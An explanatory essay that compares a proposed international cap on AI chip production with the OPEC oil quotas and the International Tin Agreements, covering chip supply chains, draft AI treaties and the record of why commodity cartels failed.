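# How a cap on AI chip production would differ from oil and tin cartels

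## What is being compared?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common kind, and Google designs its own, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Some researchers think AI is becoming dangerous faster than anyone is learning to make it safe, and a few of them have proposed limiting how many accelerators the world may produce in a year. Such a limit would be an output cap, but no cap on accelerator production exists.

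Governments have long tried to limit the supply of oil, tin, coffee, rubber and other commodities, usually to raise or stabilize prices, and most of the schemes broke down. The most famous is OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, which dates from 1960. The International Tin Agreements, six successive treaties beginning in 1956, had unusually elaborate mechanisms and ended in default. OPEC and the tin agreements are different kinds of arrangement, and a cap on chips would be a third kind, so the terms need to be defined first.

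### Cartels, agreements, quotas and buffer stocks

A producer cartel is a group of producers that agree to limit output or fix prices. If they all sell less, the price rises, and the increase more than makes up for the lost sales if buyers can't easily do without the product. The extra profit on each unit is called a scarcity rent. Such agreements usually break competition law when companies make them, but usually not when governments do. OPEC is the standard example, although it rejects the label (The National, 2023). In 2023 it had 13 members, and ten other states cooperated with it under the name OPEC+.

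An international commodity agreement is a treaty that manages the price or supply of a commodity, often with consuming countries as members. Consuming countries have a reason to sign because a price collapse tends to close mines and cause a shortage a few years later. The tin agreements gave producing and consuming countries votes on the same council. A cartel differs mainly in that its buyers have no say in its decisions.

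A quota is the maximum amount that one producer may make or export in a period. A limit on the total has no effect until somebody divides it into quotas, and much of the quarrelling is over how to divide it. Suppose a limit pushes the price of a tonne to $150 while an extra tonne costs $100 to produce. Any member that sells a tonne above its quota makes $50 on it, provided the others keep to theirs. Producers outside the agreement can make the same $50 without breaking any promise. Output that escapes the limit in either way is called leakage.

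A buffer stock is a store of the commodity. Its manager buys when the price falls towards an agreed floor and sells when it rises towards an agreed ceiling. This moves supply from one year to another without changing how much the mines produce, so it works only while the manager has money to buy with or metal to sell. A buffer stock would suit accelerators badly because, unlike tin, they soon become outdated in storage. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because newer generations make them obsolete within years or even months.

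### How an accelerator gets made

Nvidia's H100 makes a convenient example. It came out in 2022 and is no longer a leading chip, but people who draft rules for AI hardware still use it as a yardstick. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measure all computing capacity in "H100-equivalents". (Their text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a research group in California.)

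**Design.** Nvidia designs chips and owns no factories. According to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, designing a chip takes thousands of engineers several years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a layout, drawn up in specialised software, that determines how fast the chip can calculate and how much power it draws. A cap could not limit the number of chips at this stage, because the same layout can be used to make one chip or a million. A regulator could approve or forbid particular designs, but that would restrict the type of chip without limiting how many are made.

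**Wafer processing.** The layout goes to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for other firms and makes almost all of the world's accelerators. Machines in its factories, called fabs, take months to build up the circuits layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer. The finest layers need EUV lithography, which prints the pattern with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. One wafer yields a few dozen processors the size of an H100's, some of them faulty.

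Inspectors could count wafers or the processors cut from them. A simple wafer count would be crude, because related production lines also make processors for phones. Counting EUV machines would be even cruder. A cap on the machines would limit the capacity to make many kinds of advanced chips, and total output would respond only slowly because the machines already in fabs would keep working.

**High-bandwidth memory (HBM).** A processor this fast would spend much of its time waiting for data from ordinary memory. HBM reduces the wait by stacking memory chips on top of one another right beside the processor. Three companies make it: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of it. Scher and colleagues list a large amount of HBM among the features that would let an inspector tell an AI chip from a phone chip, which makes HBM attractive to count. But the amount per accelerator differs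 between models, so a limit on HBM would only roughly limit the number of accelerators.

**Advanced packaging.** Packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC's CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate") process places them side by side on a thin layer with very dense wiring, which carries data between them far faster than a circuit board could. This step turns the parts into an accelerator. If a cap counts accelerators, this is probably the most natural place to count them.

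Some packaged units fail testing, and others work only with some of their circuits switched off. A count taken after testing matches what the company can sell. Testing also shows how fast each unit runs, so a cap set in computing power would have to use either test results or the design's rated speed.

**Server assembly.** Finally, a manufacturer fits the accelerators into servers, typically eight H100s to a machine, and adds networking, power supply and cooling. Newer Nvidia systems put 72 processors in a rack. Counting at this stage shows how much usable equipment exists, but it would miss any chip that disappeared between testing and assembly.

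The notes to MIRI's draft treaty, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, suggest monitoring several of these stages together: memory, processor fabrication and everything downstream, along with key inputs such as ASML's machines. The notes propose this for tracking, but a cap could use the same stages, taking the official number from one and checking it against the others.

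### Four measures that are easy to confuse

Proposals for controlling AI through its hardware tend to mix tracking, export limits, caps and halts. Suppose factories worldwide could produce ten million accelerators next year. With tracking alone, they would make all ten million, and the authorities would know where each one went. With export limits, they could still make ten million, but some countries could not buy any. A cap might limit production to six million, and a full halt would reduce it to zero.

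Of these, only the cap closely resembles what OPEC and the tin producers did. It leaves a scarce product on the market, somebody has to divide the permitted amount among the producers, and every producer with a share collects a scarcity rent. Under a halt there are no shares to fight over, although anyone who already owned accelerators would see their value rise. Under export limits, chipmakers simply lose customers. Evidence about quotas is therefore quite useful for judging a proposed cap, but not very useful for judging a proposed halt or export limit.

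MIRI's draft of November 2025 has elements of all four. It starts with the training of AI models. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that used more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and supervise runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. To make these rules enforceable, any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to move within 120 days to a site declared by its government and open to inspectors.

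The number 16 comes from calculating how long that many H100s would take to reach the two compute thresholds. At low numerical precision and half their top speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Somebody with a hidden group of that size could pass the lower threshold but would struggle to reach the upper one.

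Article VI would govern new chips through tracking, export controls and production halts at particular factories. The coalition would follow each chip from fabrication until its installation at a declared site. Factories that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips, while others could continue. The coalition would normally allow sales between members, but not sales to outsiders.

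Under the article's last paragraph, the Executive Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". Scher and colleagues describe limits that would leave room to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses. They worry that a member could accumulate computing capacity, leave the agreement and build a superintelligence (an AI far better than humans at every cognitive task) before anyone could stop it, and the cap is meant only to keep that head start small. The cap is optional, and because the council acts by consensus, either of its initial members, the United States and China, could block it.

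The notes on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site name a ban on producing any new AI chips as a fallback if tracking chips and preventing smuggling both prove infeasible. The drafters would rather avoid a ban because it would lose the value of chips in harmless uses. A later paper, *The Closing Window* (2026), bases its plan on the same draft and also relies on close tracking, so that only monitored data centres receive new chips.

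*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, an earlier MIRI paper by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), catalogues dozens of possible interventions but mentions a cap only in passing, listing "a maximum number of chips" as one example of a rule that fab inspections might verify. It also includes a separate plan for a moratorium on producing new AI computing hardware. Barnett and colleagues find this appealing partly because rival governments could each confirm for themselves that no new cutting-edge chips were coming out. They also judge that the technology for verifiably shutting a fab is ready now, while inspections of working fabs still need significant effort. If they are right, a halt would be easier to police than a cap, but at a far higher economic cost.

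*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by mostly independent researchers, proposes a "pause button" for AI and sets out a full quota system for chips. Authorities would first define a high-performance AI chip. Countries or blocs would then allocate production quotas to their own manufacturers, under an international agreement or an alliance of chip producers. The paper gives the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as examples, but not China, although Huawei and others there make accelerators. Manufacturers would need a licence to produce above set thresholds, and a firm that exceeded its quota could lose the licence or its access to lithography machines and design software. Governments could raise or lower the quotas as risks, demand and stockpiles changed.

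Al Ramiah and colleagues name OPEC as one of their models. Another is the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs based on how much it expects legitimate users to need. The drug quotas are a much closer match in motive, because they are meant to keep a dangerous product from spreading and have nothing to do with the makers' profits. But one government sets them, for companies under its own law. OPEC adds the experience of sovereign states trying to divide a total among themselves, which is the harder part of the plan.

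Production caps remain a minority idea even among people who favour controls on hardware. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight detailed proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Only two included production caps, the MIRI draft and the white paper Koopmanschap co-wrote, while six included tracking of chip production.

Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" belongs with the export limits. It is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to countries that fail to accept international safeguards. Under Belfield's plan, a country could import large quantities of advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The plan would begin with a registry of chips, then add a record of who holds each one, then security features in the hardware, and only at the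 last stage withhold chips from countries that stayed out. Access to chips would be the incentive to join. The plan doesn't require chips to be scarce, so TSMC could double its output and stay within the rules as long as the chips went to approved countries.

### Who has compared chips with OPEC

Outside that small literature, people who mention chips and OPEC together have usually meant something else. In a March 2024 commentary for Fortune, *The U.S. and its allies want to bring the entire chip supply*, Jaemin Lee, a professor of international economic law in Seoul, warned of "an OPEC-style cartel for the digital age" (Lee, 2024). Lee was writing about the "Chip 4" alliance, a proposal for the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to coordinate their semiconductor industries. Lee expected that if the four governments jointly steered which companies make what, and where the chips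 go, the companies would start to behave like one state-owned enterprise with several national owners, and competition and innovation would suffer. The commentary doesn't discuss AI safety or describe an agreement to produce fewer chips, but it does raise a legal problem that a cap would share. Companies that coordinate at their governments' request may still face competition authorities in countries outside the arrangement.

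In a passage of *Chip War* that appears in Energy Skeptic's *Book review of “Chip War” and the Fragility of microchips*, the historian Chris Miller writes that OPEC's 40 percent share of world oil production "looks unimpressive" next to the hold that a few firms have on chipmaking. He made the same argument in CKGSB's *bargaining chips*, an interview for a Chinese business school, comparing Saudi Arabia's share of oil with Taiwan's much larger share of the most advanced processors. These comparisons support the idea that a few companies could restrict chip supply, but they do not show whether those companies would choose to or would keep to an agreement.

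The chip industry has also had a real cartel. According to the OECD, several makers of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, fixed prices between 1998 and 2002. Two of them, Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix), are among the three companies that make HBM today. DRAM had become interchangeable between makers, and a few firms shared a lot of information, which are common conditions for collusion in any industry. The cartel was a private, illegal scheme to keep prices up, so it is a poor model for a treaty, but it shows that chip companies can collude when it is profitable.

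### Four claimed differences

Someone who expects a cap on chips to hold where the oil and tin schemes failed can point to four differences.

The most obvious difference from oil and tin is the number of producers. Several stages of AI accelerator production each depend on a few companies, so a cap that bound those companies would bind nearly the whole industry. The cap would also depend heavily on each of them, which is a risk.

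New producers would also be slow to enter the market. A high tin price brings new mines into production, but a high accelerator price cannot quickly do the same for leading-edge fabs, which take years to build and need machines from a single supplier. Belfield thinks this concentration is unlikely to change in the foreseeable future, given that it took decades and trillions of dollars to build up. A cap meant to last for decades would need the concentration to last as long, even though high prices would reward anyone who managed to enter.

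A chip cap would also differ in motive. Oil and tin producers restricted output for profit, and a member that cheated made more money. Members of a chip cap would, in theory, join because they feared what unrestricted AI might do, so a government that cheated would add to a danger it also faced. The companies holding the quotas might see cheating differently, as might a government that trusted only itself with powerful AI.

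The last difference is that some of the companies that buy accelerators have themselves argued for slower AI development, whereas oil importers never wanted OPEC to succeed. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported on one such industry proposal in September 2026. President Trump rejected it, saying the United States had to stay ahead of China, and the executive who had suggested the slowdown conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable. The proposal concerned how fast companies develop their most advanced models, and agreeing to buy fewer chips at higher prices would be a considerably bigger concession for them.

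## How did the oil and tin quotas work, and what broke them?

The tin agreements combined a buffer stock with export quotas. The International Tin Council in London, which represented the member states, set the floor and ceiling prices that the buffer stock manager had to defend. If buying tin didn't hold the floor, the Council could order the producing countries to export less.

### How the tin agreements worked

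The first price band, in 1956, ran from £640 to £880 a ton. *Operation of the International Tin Agreement* (Witzig, US Bureau of Mines, 1981) describes the rules, which divided the band into thirds. Above the ceiling, the manager had to sell until the price came down or the tin ran out. In the top third, the manager could sell to slow a rise. In the middle third, the manager could act only with the Council's permission. In the bottom third, the manager could buy to slow a fall. Below the floor, the manager had to buy until the price recovered or the money ran out.

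The producing countries paid for the first stock, in cash and metal equivalent to 25,000 tonnes of tin, or about a sixth of a year's world consumption. Some consuming countries later added voluntary contributions. Even a stock that small could move the price, because tin users can't quickly change how much they use. Witzig cites estimates that a 10 percent price rise reduces demand by only 1 to 5 percent in the short run. Assuming a middle value of 3 percent, if mines produce 5 percent more tin than users want, the price has to fall by roughly 17 percent before users take the extra metal. The stock's manager can prevent that fall by buying the surplus.

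Over several years, tin users can switch materials or use less. *The Collapse of Tin* (McFadden, 1986) cites long-run estimates that a 10 percent price rise reduces demand by 11 to 13 percent. At that rate, producers who keep the price up for long enough take in less money than if they had let it fall.

Tin export quotas came into force only when the Council declared a control period, which normally lasted one calendar quarter. The Council set a total and divided it among the producing countries in proportion to their output or exports in the last four quarters without controls. It could declare a control period only if it expected the buffer stock to hold at least 5,000 tonnes, so the stock's manager had to try buying tin first. The Council had no police powers, but a country that exceeded its quota could lose part of its next one or have to contribute more to the stock.

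The first controls began in December 1957, with a total of 27,000 tons for the opening period. A year later, the Council cut the quarterly total to 20,000 tons, then let it rise to 37,500 by 1960. It imposed controls again in 1968–69, when it aimed for a reduction of about 4 percent, and for most of 1973, when it only froze exports. In both later episodes, the buffer stock manager was selling tin while the mines were under orders to withhold it. The buffer stock was almost empty by the time prices soared in 1974.

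The producing countries together had 1,000 votes on the Council, and so did the consuming countries. Each country got five votes, plus more according to its share of production or consumption. Important decisions came to require two-thirds of the votes in each group. In 1979 Malaysia held 363 of the producers' votes, enough to block any such decision alone, because the other producers' 637 votes were 30 short of two-thirds.

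The results were mixed even in the good years. According to Mallory's *Conduct Unbecoming* (1990), the tin price was outside the band for 79 months of the first 23 years, nearly always above the ceiling. The price fell below the floor in 1958, when the Soviet Union suddenly exported large amounts of tin, most of it Chinese, and the buffer stock ran out of money. The Council then negotiated a limit on Soviet sales, and the scheme continued. Smith and Schink (1976) concluded that sales from the American strategic stockpile had done more to steady the market than the Council had.

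*The International Tin Market and Public Policy* (Rogers, 1990) explains why a rising market hid the main weakness. If the Council was slow to raise the band when prices were rising, the manager sold all the tin at a profit and was left with cash. If the Council was slow to lower the band when prices were falling, the manager ran out of cash and was left with warehouses full of tin worth less than it had cost.

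### The collapse of October 1985

By the early 1980s the tin market was falling during the world's worst recession in fifty years, and in 1981 consumption dropped to 85 percent of production. The Council raised the price band anyway. It misread the market partly because the Malaysian government had been secretly buying tin to drive up the price.

The members also disagreed about what the scheme was for. Since the 1960s the producing countries, supported by the UN's trade and development conference, had wanted it to increase poor countries' export earnings. The United States, which had joined only in 1976, would accept a scheme that smoothed the price but not one that raised it. The United States and Bolivia both stayed out of the sixth agreement, which began in 1982. Bolivia's mines were expensive to run, so it needed a higher floor price than the others would agree to.

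The floor price was 29.15 Malaysian dollars a kilogram, and McFadden notes that it didn't change between 1982 and the collapse. But the Malaysian dollar followed the US dollar, while the manager did most of the Council's trading in London, in pounds. As the US dollar rose against the pound, the floor rose from about £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to more than £10,000 in early 1985.

From April 1982 the Council's members cut their exports, eventually by almost 40 percent. Brazil, which had never joined and whose mines had the lowest costs in the world, exported more while the members exported less. Smugglers carried tin out of the member countries, much of it to a private smelter in Singapore. Malaysia asked Singapore to close the smelter, but Singapore refused. Between 1980 and 1984 the share of world production under the Council's control fell from 74 percent to 52 percent.

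The manager kept buying and ran short of cash. Banks would lend 70 to 75 percent of the value of any tin pledged as collateral, according to Rogers, and the manager used each loan to buy more tin, which was pledged in turn. A manager who started with £100 million and borrowed at 70 percent could borrow £70 million against the first purchase, £49 million against the second, and so on, ending up with £333 million of tin and £233 million of debt. A 30 percent fall in the price would then wipe out the original £100 million. The manager also paid brokers to keep tin off the market in their own names, so that it didn't count towards the official limit on the stock.

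In March 1985 the Council decided to let the manager trade below the floor without officially lowering it. The pound recovered that spring, and the tin that the banks held as security lost value in pounds. In May the Council's chairman warned members that the market might collapse and leave the Council unable to pay its debts. Canada wanted a lower floor, but Malaysia firmly opposed it. In September a group of producing countries agreed to draw up plans for a £60 million rescue, but no money arrived. The banks froze the Council's credit, and on the morning of 24 October the manager telephoned the London Metal Exchange to say that the buffer stock had run out of funds. The exchange suspended trading in tin.

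An auditors' report put the Council's gross liabilities at £897 million, about a third of it owed to banks and the rest to metal brokers. Someone had to find buyers for roughly 120,000 tonnes of tin, as much as the world used in eight months. The member governments, which included Britain, West Germany and Japan, denied that the debts were theirs, and the English courts agreed with them. Several rescue plans failed, the last one in March 1986 when Indonesia and Thailand refused to pay their shares. The creditors finally settled in 1989 for about 40 percent of what they claimed. (Rogers puts the debts at "over £300 million", which is closer to the creditors' final loss than to the gross figure.)

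The price of tin fell from £8,330 a tonne the day before the suspension to below £4,000 by March 1986. Malaysia closed 30 percent of its mines and Thailand 40 percent, and more than 20,000 Bolivian miners lost their jobs.

### Which causes mattered most?

Mallory's figures, with one from Rogers, make it possible to compare some of the causes in tonnes.

| Flow of tin | Period | Tonnes |
| --- | --- | --- |
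| World production in excess of consumption (Rogers) | 1978–83 | about 110,000 |
| Buffer stock purchases | 1982–84 | 60,807 |
| Sales from the US stockpile | 1981–83 | about 13,000 |
| Sales from the US stockpile | 1984 | 365 |
| Brazil's exports | 1984 | 14,278 |
| Smuggling from South-East Asia | 1984 | about 14,000 |

The support price probably did the most damage. The surplus was already building up before Brazil became a major exporter, and the manager made 85 percent of the 1982–84 purchases in 1982 alone, when the recession was at its worst and the Council had just raised the price band. With a lower support price, the manager would have had less tin to buy. Mallory puts the quarrel over the agreement's purpose first among the causes, which is consistent with this explanation because the quarrel is why the support price was so high and why nobody wanted to pay for it afterwards.

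The export cuts should have let the manager sell off the stock once the recession eased, but Brazil and the smugglers together put about 28,000 tonnes on the market in 1984. That total somewhat overstates the leakage, because Brazil would have exported some tin under any scheme. Even so, the members were giving up sales without getting the shortage that the cuts were meant to create. Prest (1986) concluded in *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* that such agreements need both a realistic price and control of a high proportion of production.

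Aluminium undermined the tin quotas more slowly. Two-piece aluminium cans appeared in the late 1950s, and by 1980 they had about 60 percent of the market for drinks can bodies. High tin prices made the switch more attractive. In six large industrial countries, tinplate's share of tin use fell from 39 percent in 1976 to 28 percent in 1986. Other uses made up for much of this, so world tin consumption stayed roughly flat. Aluminium therefore can't explain a crisis in one particular year, but it does explain why demand never grew enough to absorb the surplus.

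The US stockpile held 350,000 tonnes of tin in 1955, enough for two years of world consumption, and the United States had been selling parts of it since 1962. The figures support Mallory's view that it is an exaggeration to treat these sales as a major cause of the collapse, although producers blamed them. The sales of 1981–83 depressed the market while the manager was buying, but they came to only about a fifth of what the manager bought in 1982–84 and had almost stopped by 1984.

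Borrowing and exchange rates explain the date of the collapse and the size of the losses. The buffer stock also ran out of money defending the floor price in 1958, but the Council had no bank debt then, and it recovered. Anderson and Gilbert, whom both Mallory and Rogers cite, suggested that the floor might have held in 1985 if the dollar had kept rising against the pound. More likely, this would only have delayed the collapse, because the manager would still have needed new money for as long as the surplus lasted.

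A cap on AI chips could not collapse through bankruptcy like this, since nobody would have to defend a price or buy up unsold chips. But it would be just as vulnerable to producers outside the agreement.

### The producers try again without the buyers

Seven producing countries had formed the Association of Tin Producing Countries in 1983, and after the collapse they took over limiting supply. McFadden predicted in 1986 that a producers' cartel was very unlikely to work. Users could switch to other materials, some producers would stay outside and benefit from the higher price, governments had trouble controlling private miners, and the United States could sell from its stockpile at any time.

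In March 1987 the association introduced quotas meant to reduce exports by 8 percent. At first they seemed to work. Brazil and China stayed outside the association but cooperated, the surplus stocks shrank, and by April 1989 the price was back to 93 percent of its pre-crash level. Mallory, writing shortly afterwards, thought the members had shown that they could act together. But some of the reduction in supply came from mines closing all over the world, and the higher price soon brought production back. The price fell again in the second half of 1989.

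By then prospectors had found an enormous deposit at Bom Futuro, in the Brazilian Amazon, and thousands of wildcat miners had moved in. The Christian Science Monitor's *World Tin Producers Battle Glut* reported in October 1990 that illegal production in Brazil had reached an estimated 12,000 tons in 1989. Brazil and China now accounted for around 40 percent of world output, and neither had joined the producers' association. Brazil's government promised to cut production by 6 percent, the same as the members. The head of Bolivia's private mining association doubted that it could control the miners, and thought that only a cut of at least 14 percent would have raised the price much. The United States was also about to sell another 7,000 tons from its stockpile. Within four years, all of McFadden's objections had proved correct. Thoburn (1994) concluded in *The tin industry since the collapse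 of the International Tin Agreement* that sales from Brazil and China had done much to make the producers' association ineffective.

A government can accept a quota in good faith and still exceed it. Brazil did because thousands of men who had never agreed to the quota were mining with shovels in a remote forest.

### How OPEC sets quotas

OPEC has no buffer stock, so it relies on limiting production. It was founded in 1960 but first adopted formal quotas in 1982. Ministers agree on a total for the group and divide it among the members. Substantive decisions need every member's consent, so a country that dislikes its share can hold up the deal. Since 2016, OPEC has made its main supply deals jointly with Russia and the other OPEC+ states.

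Recent oil deals set each country's quota by subtracting a cut from its baseline, a reference level of production. Suppose two countries each have a baseline of 3 million barrels a day and agree to cut by 10 percent. Each may then produce 2.7 million. If one has spent billions on new wells and can now produce 4 million, it has to leave 1.3 million barrels a day in the ground, while the other, which can produce 3 million, leaves 0.3 million. The first country will ask for a higher baseline. If the total stays the same, the increase has to come out of another country's quota, and a country with declining fields won't want to give up a share it may never win back.

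There is no neutral way to set a baseline. Using past production favours the countries that were big producers when the deal began. Using capacity rewards countries for drilling wells that the quota then stops them from using, and for exaggerating how much they could produce. In July 2021 the United Arab Emirates refused to extend an OPEC+ deal until the other members raised its baseline, which went from about 3.2 million barrels a day to about 3.5 million.

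### Do the quotas hold?

In the best-known test of whether OPEC is a cartel, *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the political scientist Jeff Colgan compared how a cartel's members would behave with OPEC's production figures. New members did not cut production, or even slow its growth, after joining. Members usually did not keep to their quotas, and production usually did not follow when the quotas changed. A further test found little or no statistical effect of membership on how much a country produces.

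The most quoted result is that OPEC members produce too much 96 percent of the time, as Colgan put it in Good Authority's *OPEC the phantom menace*. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government Reconsidering OPEC*, a report of a talk by Colgan, the figure refers to the quota for OPEC as a whole between 1982 and 2009, not to each country's quota. It counts an excess of 1 percent the same as an excess of 20 percent, so it doesn't show how far production was over the limit. A group could break its quota almost constantly and still produce far less than it would have without one.

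Colgan thinks OPEC survives because the belief that it controls the oil market gives its members political influence. The energy analyst Michael Levi was less convinced, and pointed out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *OPEC Paper Tiger New Study Says Yes* that failing to find a statistically significant effect doesn't prove that there is none. Levi also suggested that OPEC might limit supply by discouraging investment. A government that expects to produce under a quota has less reason to attract companies that would drill new wells, so its capacity never grows, and even at full output it adds little to world supply. Colgan's methods would miss this effect, though Levi admitted having no idea whether it happens. In a reply that Levi published in *Does OPEC Matter?*, Colgan maintained that there is no good evidence that OPEC is a cartel.

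The case that Saudi Arabia moves prices is stronger. It produced about 12 percent of the world's oil in 2009, and it keeps idle wells that it could turn on at short notice. Oil demand, like tin demand, hardly responds to price in the short run, so one large producer can raise the price by withholding a few percent of world supply. Between 1981 and 1985 Saudi Arabia cut its production by about two-thirds to support the price while other OPEC members exceeded their quotas, then gave up and raised output. Colgan agrees that Saudi Arabia seems to use its spare capacity strategically, but sees no evidence that it is ready to discipline the other members.

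If this is right, OPEC's effect on prices depends much more on one country's willingness to lose sales than on a dozen countries keeping their promises. Colgan's results and the belief that OPEC affects the oil price can then both be true. OPEC's record on quotas is more relevant to a chip cap than its effect on prices. A single producer's restraint could keep prices high, but a cap would fail if total production regularly exceeded it.

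### The United Arab Emirates leaves

The United Arab Emirates left OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026, after 59 years. It had been expanding its oil industry for years. The state oil company, ADNOC, announced in 2024 that it could produce 4.85 million barrels a day, and the country's quota for May would have been about 3.45 million. On those figures, staying would have left almost 30 percent of its capacity unused. Petroleum Economist traced the decision to a single point five years earlier, which would fit the baseline dispute of 2021.

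In September the UAE produced 3.917 million barrels a day, according to OPEC's figures, which come from outside observers. MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026), a Reuters report, calculates that this was 470,000 barrels a day more than the May quota and 15 percent more than in February. The International Energy Agency, which advises oil-importing countries, put September production at 4.4 million. The two estimates differ by slightly more than the 470,000 barrels a day that the country supposedly gained by leaving OPEC. ADNOC told Reuters that the data were wrong but didn't say which numbers it disputed or offer any of its own.

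The Emirates seems to have outgrown its quota and left, but a war was also affecting its exports. The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since the end of February, which had disrupted oil shipments from the whole region. The Emirates moved quickly to get crude out past the Strait of Hormuz by transferring it between ships. Analysts disagree about how much leaving OPEC contributed to the increase. Rahul Choudhary of Rystad Energy said it had clearly helped. Richard Bronze of Energy Aspects gave most of the credit to the country's willingness to take risks and restart exports before its neighbours did.

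The war also removed the usual risks of leaving. Normally, a country that abandons its quota may push the price down by pumping more, or lead others to follow it. But in September, OPEC+'s other producers in the region, apart from Oman, were pumping less than their quotas allowed, and oil was scarce. The National's *Opec+ holds December oil output targets steady as Iran war disrupts supply* (2026) reported at the start of November that Brent crude, the international benchmark, was above $117 a barrel. A better test will come when the shipping routes reopen and the remaining members have to decide how much output to hold back, knowing that this will also benefit a former member that no longer limits its own.

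### How long do cartels last?

Oil and tin are famous partly because so much went wrong, so other schemes from the past century give a broader picture. According to the World Bank's *From cartels to cooperation in agriculture and metals markets*, governments signed agreements after the Second World War on wheat, sugar, coffee, cocoa and natural rubber as well as tin. On average, members produced about 65 percent of world supply. These agreements lasted longer than the pre-war ones, but all of them eventually collapsed. High prices repeatedly brought in new producers. For example, Viet Nam's rise as an exporter undermined the coffee agreement, which broke down in 1989.

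A few earlier schemes did what their members wanted. Tin producers in South-East Asia held back surplus stocks in 1921 and had sold them all by 1925. A copper cartel formed in 1918 used export quotas to clear wartime surpluses, then disbanded in 1924. Both had a limited task and ended once it was done. Their success is mildly encouraging for a chip cap intended to last a few years, but much less so for one with no end date.

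Economists know more about cartels between companies, because prosecutors have collected evidence on hundreds of them. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed many studies of these cartels in *What determines cartel success?* and found that they lasted about five years on average. Many fall apart quickly, often within a year, while others last a decade or more. The average also varies somewhat between studies. Cartels that the US government prosecuted between 1890 and 1969 had lasted 7.5 years on average. In one sample of modern international cartels, the average was just under six years, with a standard deviation of 5.25 years, so a life of one year or eleven would not have been unusual.

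The review found that cheating breaks up some cartels, but that the bigger problems are new producers and the difficulty of revising an agreement when conditions change. Likewise, smuggling hurt the Tin Council, but Brazil's growing tin output and a price floor that nobody could lower hurt it more.

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) distinguishes cartels that competition authorities ended from those that ended on their own, through cheating, quarrels or new competitors. Its statistical model estimates how various conditions change a cartel's chance of ending at any given moment. Cartels became more likely to end after 1995, when the authorities began to pursue international ones harder. Market interest rates had little effect, but a member's own financial health mattered. A company short of cash cares more about a quick sale today than about what it would earn from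 high prices over the next ten years.

They also found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were less likely to collapse on their own, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. They wrote that "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels," but retaliation may be a sign that a cartel is already in trouble rather than a cause of its collapse.

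There are two reasons to be careful about applying these results to a chip cap. The data come only from cartels that were caught, and those that escaped detection may have lasted longer. The cartels were also secret agreements between companies, whereas governments with a treaty wouldn't have to hide it from competition authorities and could send inspectors openly. So only the cartels that collapsed without the authorities breaking them up are a useful guide.

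Between them, the oil, tin and company cases suggest six causes of failure to look for in a chip cap:

- Producers outside the agreement expand, as Brazil did in tin.
- Members exceed their quotas, or governments can't control the producers on their own territory.
- Costs and capacity change, and the members can't agree on new shares.
- Buyers find a substitute or learn to manage with less.
- Somebody outside the scheme's control holds a large stock and can release it.
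- One member can veto a change that the scheme needs in order to survive.

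## Is a handful of chip makers easier to bind than a dozen oil states?

OPEC's dozen or so governments must all agree before the group can change its quotas. Several steps in making an AI accelerator depend on just one to three companies, so a cap should need fewer parties to agree. How many fewer depends on which step the cap applies to, and on whether companies could keep to the cap without their governments' involvement.

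### Who makes what

Lithography is the most concentrated step, with ASML as the only maker of EUV machines. Its two rivals, Nikon and Canon, never got the technology to work commercially, according to the OECD.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that TSMC has about 90 percent of leading-edge fabrication. Samsung and Intel compete for most of the rest. TSMC's share of accelerators is higher still. The company said in 2024 that 99 percent of them used its technology. Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) gives newer figures, but for all contract chipmaking, including older kinds of chip. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC took 72.5 percent of that revenue, Samsung 5.9 percent and China's SMIC 5.4 percent. Intel was not in the top ten. SMIC's closeness to Samsung is weak evidence about the leading edge, because much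 of SMIC's recent growth came from suppliers to PC makers stocking up early.

Shares of the high-bandwidth memory market are less lopsided and change quickly. SK Hynix had 50 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). Samsung's share had been 21 percent a quarter earlier. Samsung probably overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with sales of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. The broker Bernstein estimated those sales from Korean export statistics, as reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026).

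Quotas would be hard to divide in a market like this. Samsung would get 21 percent of the permitted memory if the baseline were the first quarter, but 33 percent if it were the second, so SK Hynix would have strong reason to insist on the first. The United Arab Emirates had the same dispute with OPEC, but its capacity took years to outgrow its baseline, while Samsung's sales outgrew theirs in three months.

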